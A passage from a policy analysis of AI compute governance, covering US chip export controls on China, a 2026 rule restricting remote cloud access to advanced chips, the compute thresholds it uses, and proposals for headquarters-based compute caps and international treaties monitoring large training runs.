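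IFP estimated that this could allow up to a million chips into China, with about four times the computing power of all the AI chips China could make itself in 2026. On those figures, refusing the exports would cut China's new supply by 80%. That is a lot of leverage, but only if China can't get the chips some other way. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary. A country's own chipmakers can also catch up, and they have more reason to try if their customers can't import chips.

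Chip controls limit how much computing people can do but not what they do with it. They also act slowly. If a government stopped all sales today, developers could still use every chip they had already bought, whereas a regulator could halve the number of allowances next year.

### The American rule on remote access

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent chips that they could not import. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security advised in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud did not count as an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Buying chips was already more restricted. Quartz (2026) reported in May that licence requirements for chips sold to Chinese companies also covered their subsidiaries outside China.

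A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo.

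Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's guide, explains that "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its rated speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. At 40% of their rated speed, these chips would take just over a year to perform 10²⁵ FLOP.

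The rule counts data centres together if they are linked and share work as a single system, so an operator cannot avoid it by dividing a cluster between connected buildings. It also applies if an operator imports chips for one purpose and later rents them to Chinese customers. Operators that were already providing this much computing have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Stan reports that recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt, so operators might be able to avoid the rule by reclassifying other work as recommendation.

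This restricts access but does not cap the total computing that Chinese companies may do, and nobody has to count their operations. It still shows how a government can regulate computing in other countries. The condition depends on where the customer is headquartered, and the government enforces it through suppliers that want American chips.

A compute cap could likewise apply to companies based on where they are headquartered. If American companies needed allowances for their computing anywhere in the world, they could not avoid the cap by building in Johor. Such a rule could cover most of the world's AI computing power without a treaty, because American companies own most of it. To escape, a company would have to move its headquarters or sell its foreign operations. The main weakness is that foreign competitors would need no allowances and could take American companies' customers, unless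 the government also charged for services sold in the United States.

It is too early to tell how well the remote-access rule works. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion in AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule was issued. SemiAnalysis also says Chinese developers may train more at home and run inference abroad. If they do, the rule will have moved some computing back to China, where American regulators have less influence over it.

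Supply had started to tighten before the rule. Downing (2026) reported on 9 November, in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, that Nvidia's partners faced a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers and that black-market prices for racks of its B300 chips had reached $2.8 million. High prices suggest that the controls make chips scarce in China, but also that smugglers have a strong reason to keep supplying them.

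### Agreement between countries

If every country with many AI chips adopted the same cap, companies could not avoid it by moving their computation abroad. But each country would gain investment by staying out, and that gain would grow as more countries joined and allowances there became more expensive.

Access to chips could give countries a reason to join. The AI diffusion rule, which the November rule formally rescinded, would have worked partly this way. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that a country's quota could rise if providers met security standards and agreed to strict reporting. The November rule relies more on threats. Stan reports that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or new licence requirements.

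A treaty meant to prevent dangerous AI would need to go further than one meant to save energy, because a single large training run outside the treaty could defeat its purpose. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) describes a proposal by Scher and colleagues for an agreement that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Governments would monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and owners would have to register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. Rahman concludes that, because developers can increasingly spread training across many sites, inspectors cannot rely only on spotting large data centres and also need to track chips, examine financial records and protect whistleblowers.
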